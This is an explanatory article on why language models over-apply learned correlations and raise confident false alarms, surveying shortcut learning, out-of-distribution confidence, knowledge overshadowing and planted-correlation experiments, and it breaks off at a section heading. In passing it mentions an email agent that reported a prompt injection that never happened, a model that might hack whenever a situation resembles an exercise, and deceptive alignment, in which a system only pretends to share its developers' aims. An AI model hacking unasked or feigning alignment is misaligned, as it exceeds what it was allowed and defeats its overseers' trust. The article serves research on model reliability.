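# How language models over-apply learned associations on unfamiliar inputs

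## What it means for a model to over-apply an association

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would get a higher probability. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that understanding the strengths and weaknesses of these systems requires considering that they were trained to predict the next word in internet text.

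After pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training, which is all the training that comes afterward, turns it into an assistant. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes an early version of this process. People ranked a model's responses, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well, to bring the responses closer to the character of an assistant. The resulting model, InstructGPT, became the first ChatGPT after further changes. Developers also fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose.

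Both stages of training score a model's output, and for the most part neither scores the reasons behind it. If a feature of the input predicts the right output, training strengthens the connection between them, even if the feature has nothing to do with why the output is right. Grammar can be such a feature. In *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe reports for MIT News that a model can come to link a sentence pattern with a particular topic, and then answer from the pattern instead of from what it has learned about the subject. "Where is Paris located?", for example, has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

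Suppose a model has seen the phrase "out of reach of children" almost entirely on bleach bottles, medicine leaflets and battery packets. A grandmother types, "I keep the biscuit tin out of reach of children, or there would be none left by Sunday. What else could I bake?" The model replies with advice about accidental poisoning.

The phrase is the cue, the feature of the input that triggers the reply. The association is the learned tendency for that cue to make a certain output, here a warning, more likely. The training distribution is the range of inputs the model trained on and their relative frequencies. In those inputs, the phrase nearly always appeared with a danger. A model over-applies an association when it acts on that association in a case where the underlying link does not hold, as with the biscuit tin. The reply is also a false alarm, a report or refusal in response to a danger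 that is not present.

Training favours the cue because relying on it alone removes most of the penalty for wrong predictions. Suppose 1,000 training passages contain the phrase, and 980 of them go on to mention a hazard. The penalty in pre-training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually followed. A model that ignored the phrase and gave even odds would incur an average penalty of 0.69 per passage. A model that always gave "hazard" a probability of 98% after the phrase would incur about 0.10. The phrase alone therefore removes roughly six sevenths of the penalty, and learning to tell biscuit tins from bleach can remove at most the remaining seventh. Real models do learn much of this distinction, because words such as "bake" indicate the harmless use, and a current model would very probably get this example right. Errors are more likely where the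 harmless use is even rarer or the surrounding words give less help.

The link in that example is usually reliable but fails once. If the model were used on a website for family recipes, the link would become a spurious correlation, which is one that holds in the training data but not in the cases the model is later used for. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the use as well as the data. A link can also stop holding over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that signaled a negative opinion until people started using it as slang for something good.

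Training data sometimes fit an unintended rule as well as the intended one. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a model fine-tuned to distinguish computer code from prose, using examples in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. When later given Spanish prose or English code, the model classified it by language. According to the post, a model that receives instructions to hack only during cybersecurity exercises might similarly learn to hack whenever something looks like an exercise, whether or not it is instructed to.

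A control prompt, which is the same prompt without the cue, can help show whether the cue caused the response. If "I keep the biscuit tin on a high shelf" gets a recipe and the original wording gets a page on poisons, the cue probably made the difference. A single pair of responses is weak evidence because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the comparison needs many repetitions.

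### What "out of distribution" means for text

Over-application is easiest to picture on inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. For example, if an image classifier trained only on photographs of dog breeds is shown a cat, none of the labels it can give is correct.

A model trained on much of the internet has no such obvious edge. Most sentences of any length never appeared word for word in its training data, yet it handles most of them without difficulty. It can even answer sensible questions about an object that the user has just made up. An input therefore can't be called unfamiliar just because its exact wording is new, and nobody has agreed on a better test. Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that the field has no formal definition of out-of-distribution text, and that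 the usual notion is loose enough to cover almost any sample. This makes it very hard to refute someone who blames a failure on out-of-distribution text.

Elangovan and colleagues' own case suggests that the standard explanation, that the inputs were out of distribution, can hide the real fault. They examined a model fine-tuned to find statements in biomedical abstracts that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the official test set, 62.5% of its positive findings were right. When experts checked 30 of its high-confidence findings on a wider selection of abstracts from the same database, PubMed, 6 were right. Elangovan and colleagues then built a simple decision tree that used only surface features, such as how close together the protein names were and how much of the sentence they took up. Its outputs on the wider selection closely matched the model's,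 with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The same kind of tree had matched the true answers in the test set at only 0.55, so the model had apparently learned the surface pattern more than the chemistry. They concede that this agreement does not prove what caused the errors, and a sample of 30 is small, but the result is a reason not to treat "unfamiliar input" as a complete explanation.

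Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, also say that true out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with very large training sets. They therefore train a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories in which they expect no spelling mistakes. Misspelt words are outside that model's training distribution by construction, which is not true of a commercial model because it has certainly been trained on some.

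An assistant also has more than one training distribution. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, point out that a situation can be present in the pre-training data but absent from post-training, where they believe models acquire most of their safety behaviour. The biscuit tin could be an example. The internet surely has plenty of jokes about hiding sweets from children, but a dataset for teaching a model to spot household dangers might have none.

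An out-of-distribution input can be defined as one that is rare in, or absent from, the training distribution. This is a matter of degree, and the direction in which an input differs from the training data matters as well as the distance. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a post by a former researcher on neural network models of the brain, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is barely outside the training set. A four-tined fork, for a network that has seen only three and five tines, falls in a gap between familiar cases. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far outside the training set.

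A language model may handle one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another, so it helps to separate unfamiliar wording, unfamiliar combinations and unfamiliar situations.

Unusual wording means an ordinary request written with misspellings, dialect, dense jargon or the like. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Typos are common online, but exam questions full of them presumably are not, so this case also partly involves an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. The fall in accuracy does not show that over-application caused it, because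 a model can also fail to follow a question without relying on a false cue.

An unusual combination is an input whose parts are all familiar to the model but have rarely or never appeared together. Examples are Spanish prose, for the classifier that had seen Spanish only in code, and a safety phrase next to a biscuit tin. These inputs are difficult for a model that relies on cues because nothing on the surface looks strange and each part triggers its own well-practised association. The model's output depends on which association is stronger.

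A situation may be unusual even when its wording is ordinary, because the model's role or the consequences of its output have changed. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives an extreme example, in which a system trained as a chatbot has to make decisions about running the world. A smaller example would be the grandmother's sentence arriving in an inbox that a model manages on its own, with permission to telephone a poisons unit. The text is the same, but the habit that used to give her an irrelevant paragraph now sends an ambulance. A test built from misspelt exam questions would reveal very little about how a model handles this kind of change.

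### Other errors that look similar

A hallucination is a confident output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. Over-application can produce one, but many hallucinations come from missing knowledge. A model asked for the birthday of a little-known engineer may supply a date because it has no stored fact and a date usually follows such a question. Giving it the engineer's biography would probably fix that. The grandmother's message, by contrast, already contained everything the model needed. The two failures call for different remedies, although the boundary between them is not sharp, since answering birthday questions with dates is itself a learned association.

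In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between hallucination and unsupported inference. They use "hallucination" to refer to whether individual statements are true. A model can get every statement right and still infer a connection among them that the evidence does not support.

Sound generalisation is harder to distinguish from over-application, because it seems to be the same process applied to an association that holds. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* on five open models with between seven and nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people. In one version, people who lived in Paris spoke French. In others, the two facts were paired arbitrarily, such as living in Paris and programming in Java. The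 training data included the first fact for everyone but the second for only a fifth of the people, and the models then had to supply the second for the rest.

The score was the average rank of the expected answer among the candidates, with 0 for first place. On the real pairing of cities and languages, all five models scored between 0.00 and 0.13. On four arbitrary pairings, the scores ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Random guessing among the five possible answers of the right kind would average 2, and 17 of the 20 arbitrary scores were below that, some only slightly. The models learned the false links less reliably than the true one, which pre-training probably helped them learn, but they still learned most of the false links, in some cases from as few as four examples per pairing. Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why training treats causal and accidental links alike.

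The Java answer fits the training sentences, in which every Parisian whose programming language came up used Java. It is wrong because where people live does not determine which programming language they use, and a model can learn that only from outside those sentences. This makes over-application hard to remove at its source, since a crude fix would also remove the model's ability to conclude that a Parisian speaks French.

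Over-application also differs from deliberate deception. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) contrasts deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' aims, with goal drift, a gradual change in the aims themselves. Deceptive alignment requires strategic awareness, while goal drift can result from unplanned shifts in how a system represents concepts. Over-application is like confusion in this respect, because the model that warns about biscuits need not have computed the right answer and withheld it. However, a mistaken report and a dishonest one may read identically, and a control prompt can show only whether the cue changed the output, not why.

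### The phrase "seeing ghosts"

"Seeing ghosts" informally describes a model that reports a pattern, threat or meaning that is not there. The phrase would fit the email agent in madewithlove's *my email agent invented a prompt injection then fell for it*, which reported an attack that had not happened. It has no technical definition and describes the symptom without implying a particular cause.

The nearest technical term is illusory pattern perception, which Mai and colleagues take from the psychology of people who find meaningful links in random data. They define it as a difference:

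IPP = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

Here S is the evidence and r is a possible relation among its parts. E_M is how strongly the model or person M perceives that relation, and E_evid is how strongly the evidence supports it. A positive value means that M perceives a stronger relation than the evidence supports. Experimenters can't observe E_M directly, so they have to estimate it from choices or ratings.

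The definition does not specify what causes the excess. A learned association is one possible cause, but a question that presses the model to choose between two equal options could be another, so a positive score alone is weak evidence of over-application. Mai and colleagues also distinguish the phenomenon from robustness failures, in which odd or corrupted input disrupts otherwise valid reasoning. They study false connections that models draw from clean, ordinary input, though over-application can happen with either kind of input.

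Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, uses "ghosts" differently, to mean the models themselves. He sees them as digital entities that come from imitating what people have put on the internet, whereas animals come from evolution. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said of AI developers that "we're not building animals. We're building ghosts or spirits". Willison notes that the remark refers back to Karpathy's blog post *Animals vs Ghosts*.

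## Theory: why learned correlations produce confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

In the biscuit-tin example, a model could remove about six sevenths of its training penalty by relying on a single phrase. This explains why a model learns such a cue, but not why it would keep using the cue after learning something more reliable, or why the resulting mistakes can come with high confidence. Several theories address these questions, mostly by analysing systems much simpler than a language model, so their assumptions matter.

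### Why a false cue survives training

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many earlier failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. Both rules fit the training pictures, so nothing in the data favoured shapes over positions, and a test set with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

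In one of the errors that Geirhos and colleagues collect, an image classifier labels a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". Collecting more pictures does not necessarily prevent this kind of error, because most sheep do stand on grass.

It is harder to see why a network would use a false cue when a valid one is always right and the false one is only usually right. One older explanation is that the valid cue is noisy in practice, so the best classifier has to use both. Another is that the false cue is simpler to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set up tasks in which neither explanation applies, and the false cue still survived. Their running example is telling cows from camels when most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. They assume that:

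- the animal's shape always determines the right label;
- the range of shapes is the same in training and in later use;
- among animals of one kind, shape and background are independent;
- the background takes only two values in training;
- the input presents shape and background as separate features.

Their theorems concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and check whether the total is positive. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, ordinary training approaches this classifier if it runs long enough.

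Suppose there are 1,000 animals, of which 950 stand on their usual background. A classifier that uses only shape needs shape weights that fit all 1,000. A classifier that also uses the background can let it handle most of the 950, and then needs shape weights that fit only the 50 exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues observed in real image data that fitting more examples takes larger weights, a fact they rely on but do not explain. The mixed strategy is therefore cheaper, and the max-margin classifier adopts it. They call this a geometric skew. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole set. If the background has the value +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

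1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

For example, if r = 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. Putting a cow on sand then lowers its score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify a cow that had only the required score of 1. If the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper limit on w is zero.

A model can also keep relying on a false cue because training stops before the cue's influence fades. Early on, every example contributes about equally, and the first update raises the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples with the usual background. If p is 0.9, this factor is 0.8, compared with 1 for a shape feature of the same size. Later updates could remove the background weight, but they shrink as the errors shrink. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to that of shape falls only in proportion to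 1/ln t, where t is training time. Halving that influence therefore requires roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

They tested this second mechanism, statistical skew, in neural networks. They started with a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples in which the false cue agreed with the label until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating examples doesn't change the geometry of the data, but the networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue.

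Real networks are nonlinear, and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found that this makes the problem worse. The paper distinguishes how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, one feature was right 90% of the time, and another was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in the input. The networks relied on the larger feature more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed little of this bias. This is compatible with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues, who count any use of a cue that will later fail. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond what is optimal for the training data, where some use of the weaker feature is justified.

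Hermann and colleagues worked with artificial data and images. In text, a stock phrase is presumably easier to extract than a writer's purpose, which depends on many words at once, so the same bias would favour the phrase. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that large language models can also exploit shortcuts.

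### Confidence far from the training data

A false cue can make an answer wrong without making it confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier can assign nearly 100% probability to one answer on inputs very different from its training data.

A ReLU network consists of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The possible inputs fall into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores of the classes are

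f(x) = Vx + a

where V and a are constants for that region. Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the path eventually reaches a last region and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes are exactly tied, one has the highest rate, and its lead grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, then gives that class a probability that approaches 1.

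If there are two classes and the leading class's score is ahead by half of α, its probability is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. Increasing α makes the input larger but doesn't make it look any more like a member of the class. Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one of small photographs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, cannot prevent the effect, because the divided lead still grows without limit as α increases.

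Hein and colleagues also proved that a different design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its data. This kind of network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class can also prevent this high confidence, because the extra class outscores the original ones far from the data.

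The proof does not carry over directly to language models because it requires inputs whose numerical values can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not strictly apply even to images, because pixel values have a maximum. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model represents each token by a fixed list of numbers, so a user cannot scale those numbers up.

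Language models also contain layer normalisation or a close relative of it, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of an idealised, infinitely wide network within a limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without it, some training sets make the output grow indefinitely. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, because they also showed that some networks with layer normalisation fit the training data equally well but have no such limit.

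A classifier can be very confident even when its scores are limited, since a lead of 10 gives a probability of 99.995%. The point that carries over from Hein and colleagues is therefore modest. A classifier's confidence need not measure how familiar the input is, because training rewards confidence where there are data and doesn't constrain it elsewhere.

### Drift towards a default answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs of their networks tended to converge on the best answer that a network could give without seeing the input at all. They call this the optimal constant solution:

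f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the penalty for answering f when the label is yᵢ. For an ordinary classifier, f* is the frequency of each label in training. If a filter were trained on 70% harmless messages and 30% attacks, its predictions would drift towards those percentages.

Kang and colleagues saw this pattern across eight datasets and three kinds of penalty, though only one dataset consisted of text. They also traced a mechanism inside trained networks. Familiar inputs produce activity that lines up with the directions the later layers respond to. Activity from unfamiliar inputs lines up less well, so it fades from layer to layer, leaving mostly the network's built-in constants, which were close to f*.

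The two findings are compatible because Hein and colleagues study what happens as an input grows without limit, while Kang and colleagues mostly study rotated, noisy or restyled inputs of ordinary size. Hein and colleagues' measurements also show some of the same drift. Their photograph classifier's average confidence fell from 95% on ordinary test images to 83% on noise, but with ten classes and no object in the picture, it should have been about 10%.

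Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, one of which looks like an over-applied association. When they added speckled noise to photographs given to a network trained to estimate people's ages, the estimates rose, moving away from the default. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles and that the noise supplied the texture, though they did not test this separately. If they are right, the output drifts to the default on unfamiliar inputs unless the input happens to contain a learned cue, in which case the network applies the association.

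A language model's default response to unfamiliar questions seems to depend on a narrower set of examples, the fine-tuning questions that its pre-training did not equip it to answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer the questions its pre-training has equipped it for. On the others, the model can reduce its training loss only by learning which kinds of answer usually go with questions it cannot handle. They predict that it will later give the same kinds of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

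They tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B and measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on a question before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice exam questions. The correct answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers attached to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the fine-tuned model favoured the right letter when the question was familiar and approached an even split between B and C as questions became less familiar. In another experiment, they attached "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data, and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, how often the model gave that reply was no longer related to how unfamiliar the question was.

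Reinforcement learning produced a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was the better policy, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It declined them when declining scored 0. Similarly, models trained to score other models' answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general if all the unfamiliar examples in their training were correct answers. By the same logic, a security filter whose hardest training examples were nearly all attacks should treat whatever it cannot interpret as an attack, although Kang and colleagues did not test this. Their experiments also cover only questions that resemble the fine-tuning examples in style, so they provide little evidence about prompts in an unfamiliar format.

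The default can also change with a model's size. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) treats repetition, degenerate text and hallucination as fallback behaviours that appear when a model is uncertain. In the Pythia family of open models, the larger ones repeated facts less often and produced more correct facts and more hallucinations. Plausible hallucinations are harder to notice than repetition.

### When a common pattern hides a rare detail

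A model can also answer wrongly when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer, because a more common pattern shares most of the prompt's words. Zhang, Li and colleagues named this knowledge overshadowing in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), they tried to predict how often it happens. In one of their examples, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the country's name outweighed the word "singer".

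They consider two groups of training statements that share some text. The common group has m statements and leads to answer A, and the rare group has n statements and leads to answer B. Only a short distinguishing detail tells the groups apart. Overshadowing happens when the prompt contains the rare group's detail and the model gives answer A anyway. The relative hallucination rate R is the probability of that error divided by the probability that the model gives answer A when A is right. Three variables affect it:

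- P = m/n, how much more common the common group is;
- L, the length of the shared text plus the detail, divided by the length of the detail;
- S, the size of the model.

In the North Korean example, the detail is one token and the rest of the prompt is six, so L is 7. Zhang and colleagues trained models on artificial data made of randomly chosen tokens, changing one variable at a time, and found that

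R(P) = α log(P/P₀), R(L) = β log(L/L₀), R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

where α, β, γ and the quantities with a zero are constants that they fitted to the results. Under this law, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, so going from 5:1 to 10:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. All the artificial statements were true by construction, so the errors did not come from falsehoods in the data.

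To test the law, Zhang and colleagues used the constants from the artificial data to predict errors in models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which is a good fit for a law carried over from random tokens to sentences. For a true rate of 50%, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 46% or 54%.

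The law can hold only over a middle range, because a logarithm grows without limit and turns negative for small values, whereas R cannot be negative or rise indefinitely. The equations also describe each variable separately, not how the variables combine. Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical bound showing that a model should generalise better on the common group as P and L increase. The bound parallels the law, but it concerns errors on the common group, and the logarithms do not follow from it. The finding that larger models overshadow more comes from models far smaller than current ones. For the large commercial models of the time, the evidence is a few selected cases. In one, GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive, but answered 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead".

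### What a change in base rates does

Some confident errors need no false cue at all. Consider a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. How far anyone should trust its alarms depends on how common attacks are. For 100,000 messages, the numbers are:

| Share of attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
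| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |

The detector is the same in every row, and what it learned about attacks is still correct. When one message in 1,000 is an attack, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1% to make half its alarms right. This calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed when the messages change, but they may well get worse on unfamiliar messages.

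The same change makes the detector's stated confidence wrong. Suppose it trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, and meets a message whose features are 99 times as common in attacks. A 99% chance of attack would be correct if half of all messages were still attacks. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, the odds are 99 to 999, or a chance of about 9%. Developers often add extra examples of rare dangers to training sets so that the model has enough to learn from, which causes this error unless they correct for the difference in rates.

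Networks learn base rates, sometimes instead of the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, though it had learned little about the disease. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

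*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) shows a similar effect in a language model trained with COCONUT, a method that lets a model work through a problem in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers trained the model on multiple-choice questions rearranged so that C was correct 75% of the time. About 70% of its wrong answers were then C, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained on the original arrangement. Its accuracy fell only slightly, so the bias would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

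### The argument from omitted details

Another argument is that people telling a story, or describing a fault to a mechanic, leave out nearly everything that doesn't matter. If a story mentions an unlocked back door, somebody will probably come through it. Playwrights call this principle Chekhov's gun. A model that learns to predict such text would learn that a detail probably matters if it is mentioned. But door logs, inboxes and sensor readings include many details that don't matter. A model that read a door log as if a storyteller had chosen each entry would wrongly infer a burglary from routine entries.

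If this were true, it would be an unusually general source of false alarms, because the mere presence of a detail would be the cue. It is also hard to test, because other explanations also predict that adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt will change the answer. Longer prompts may be harder, and a model trained on school exercises may have learned to use every number in a problem.

Testing more specific predictions would distinguish between these explanations. Mentioning that a door is unlocked should mislead a model more than mentioning that it is blue, even if both details are equally irrelevant and the sentences are equally long, because a door's colour seldom affects the plot of a story. The effect should also be smaller when the same facts are given as a raw log instead of prose. No published experiment appears to make either comparison, so the argument remains a conjecture.

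The overshadowing results count against its strongest version, in which a text predictor treats every detail as significant. A writer who specifies that the cat in the box is dead presumably has a reason, yet GPT-4o still overlooked the word in the longer prompt. The internet also contains plenty of rambling and machine-generated text with details that often don't matter, and training would penalize a model that treated them all as significant. A weaker version remains possible, in which a model gives a detail the importance it usually had in similar text, which can be too much or too little.

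A narrower form of the argument concerns post-training. If developers train an assistant only on conversations in which it succeeds, a request becomes a sign that the task is possible and that the assistant has everything it needs. The model may then invent a missing file or fact that a smooth conversation would have contained. The trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues gives this some support. When every training question came with its correct answer, including questions beyond the model's knowledge, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" changed the model's behavior. However, the experiment involved missing facts and did not directly test missing files or tools.

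### Whether the errors are predictable

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) argue in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* that language models work by context-directed extrapolation. A model extends regularities from its training data to new cases, and the prompt selects which regularities it uses. The model hallucinates when the relevant data are missing, when the prompt doesn't lead the model to use them, or when the extrapolation falls outside the range of correct answers. Like McCoy and colleagues in *Embers of autoregression*, they explain failures by what the model trained on, but they go further and conclude that the capabilities of these models are "predictable, controllable" and give no reason to fear that agency will emerge uncontrollably.

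They argue that models do more than repeat likely text. After seeing two sums whose answers are each one too high, a model will answer 12 to 8 + 3, although 11 is surely the more common continuation. They also argue that models fail at simple tasks that require real reasoning. In one planning test with coloured blocks, GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the problems and people solved 78%. Models have since improved so much that GPT-4's failures no longer show the limits of what such systems can do.

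Some of the evidence supports the claim about predictability, which does not depend on that ceiling. Kang and colleagues could choose a model's default answer by relabelling its unfamiliar training examples. Zhang and colleagues predicted error rates on fine-tuned models from experiments on different data. But in both cases the researchers had built or labelled the training examples themselves. Zhang and colleagues say that measuring how common a piece of knowledge is in real text remains an open problem. They also could not examine the training data of leading commercial models, and neither can a company that uses one.

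Predicting a rate is also easier than predicting a particular mistake. The theory of drift towards a default did not predict that speckled noise would make faces look older, and Kang and colleagues say they do not yet know when the drift will occur. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that even very simple tasks have no single mechanism of failure. Context-directed extrapolation does not predict which regularity a model will follow when given a new prompt. Reading the prompt is not enough to determine this, because models can also use facts that appeared only in training, an ability called out-of-context reasoning.

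Unless the selected regularity can be identified in advance, almost any output fits the account, because a right answer counts as good extrapolation and a wrong one as bad extrapolation. Elangovan and colleagues similarly criticized blaming failures on out-of-distribution text. The account would become testable if someone used it to predict, before running a model, which inputs will make the model raise a false alarm.

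## Experiments that plant a false correlation in training

A finished model's mistakes are hard to predict when nobody outside the company that trained it knows which correlations its training data contained. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training data themselves. They pair a cue with an output, train a model on the pairing, and test it on inputs where the pairing fails. If the same model makes fewer errors on those inputs when trained without the pairing, the pairing caused the difference. Researchers have also planted correlations, for example with surnames, to test hallucination detectors.

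### Sentence structure as a cue

The link Zewe describes between sentence patterns and topics comes from an experiment of this kind. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. Software tags each word with its part of speech, such as adverb or proper noun, and two sentences share a template if their tags match in order, whatever the words mean.

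Swapping the adverb and both verbs in "Where is Paris located?" for others gives "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the grammatical template but has no meaning. If a model still answers "France", it may have learned to associate the template with questions about countries, or the word "Paris" may be enough to produce that answer. A control prompt can separate these explanations by putting "Paris" among equally meaningless words in a different template.

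Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned the 1, 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of Wikipedia facts and wrote a separate template for each type of fact, such as a country, a birthplace or a film's director. A country fact would read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that its meaning would not hint at the subject. The training set had 21,606 examples.

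They then asked the models to complete the pairs under five conditions, using either the usual template for that type of fact or one belonging to another type. These are the shares of correct completions for the 13-billion-parameter model that had already been through post-training, with the Paris question to illustrate each condition:

| Condition | Illustration | Usual template | Another type's template |
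|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Nonsense words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

The planted link clearly affected the model, which completed 94% of the pairs in their usual template but only 40% in another type's template. If it had just memorised that Paris goes with France, the template would have made little difference. The smaller models showed similar drops, from 93% to 42% and from 92% to 51%, so larger size did not prevent the drop. Larger models did handle paraphrases of the usual sentences better, with accuracy rising from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest.

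The results give much less support to the Paris example. Shaib and colleagues tested six models, three with post-training and three without. The models correctly completed only 7% to 28% of the nonsense prompts in the usual template. None did better on these than on nonsense in another type's template, though they should have if the template alone triggered the answer. Zewe's report that models "often" answered complete nonsense correctly is therefore stronger than these figures justify. The template seems to matter mainly when the words still form something like a sentence.

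The high score for antonyms is also hard to interpret. In the antonym version of the country sentence, Paris is perceived to "lack a superficial detachment" with France. Something that lacks detachment is attached, so a model that understood the sentence could still complete it with "France".

Vague wording also makes it unclear which answers are mistakes. One test prompt was "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", and the model continued with "province". This counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is at least as natural an ending. None of the training sentences indicated which kind of fact should complete them, so it was reasonable for the model to rely on their form. The experiment is good evidence that a template can determine which answer a model gives, but weaker evidence that a template can override a clear meaning.

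### Testing finished models for the same link

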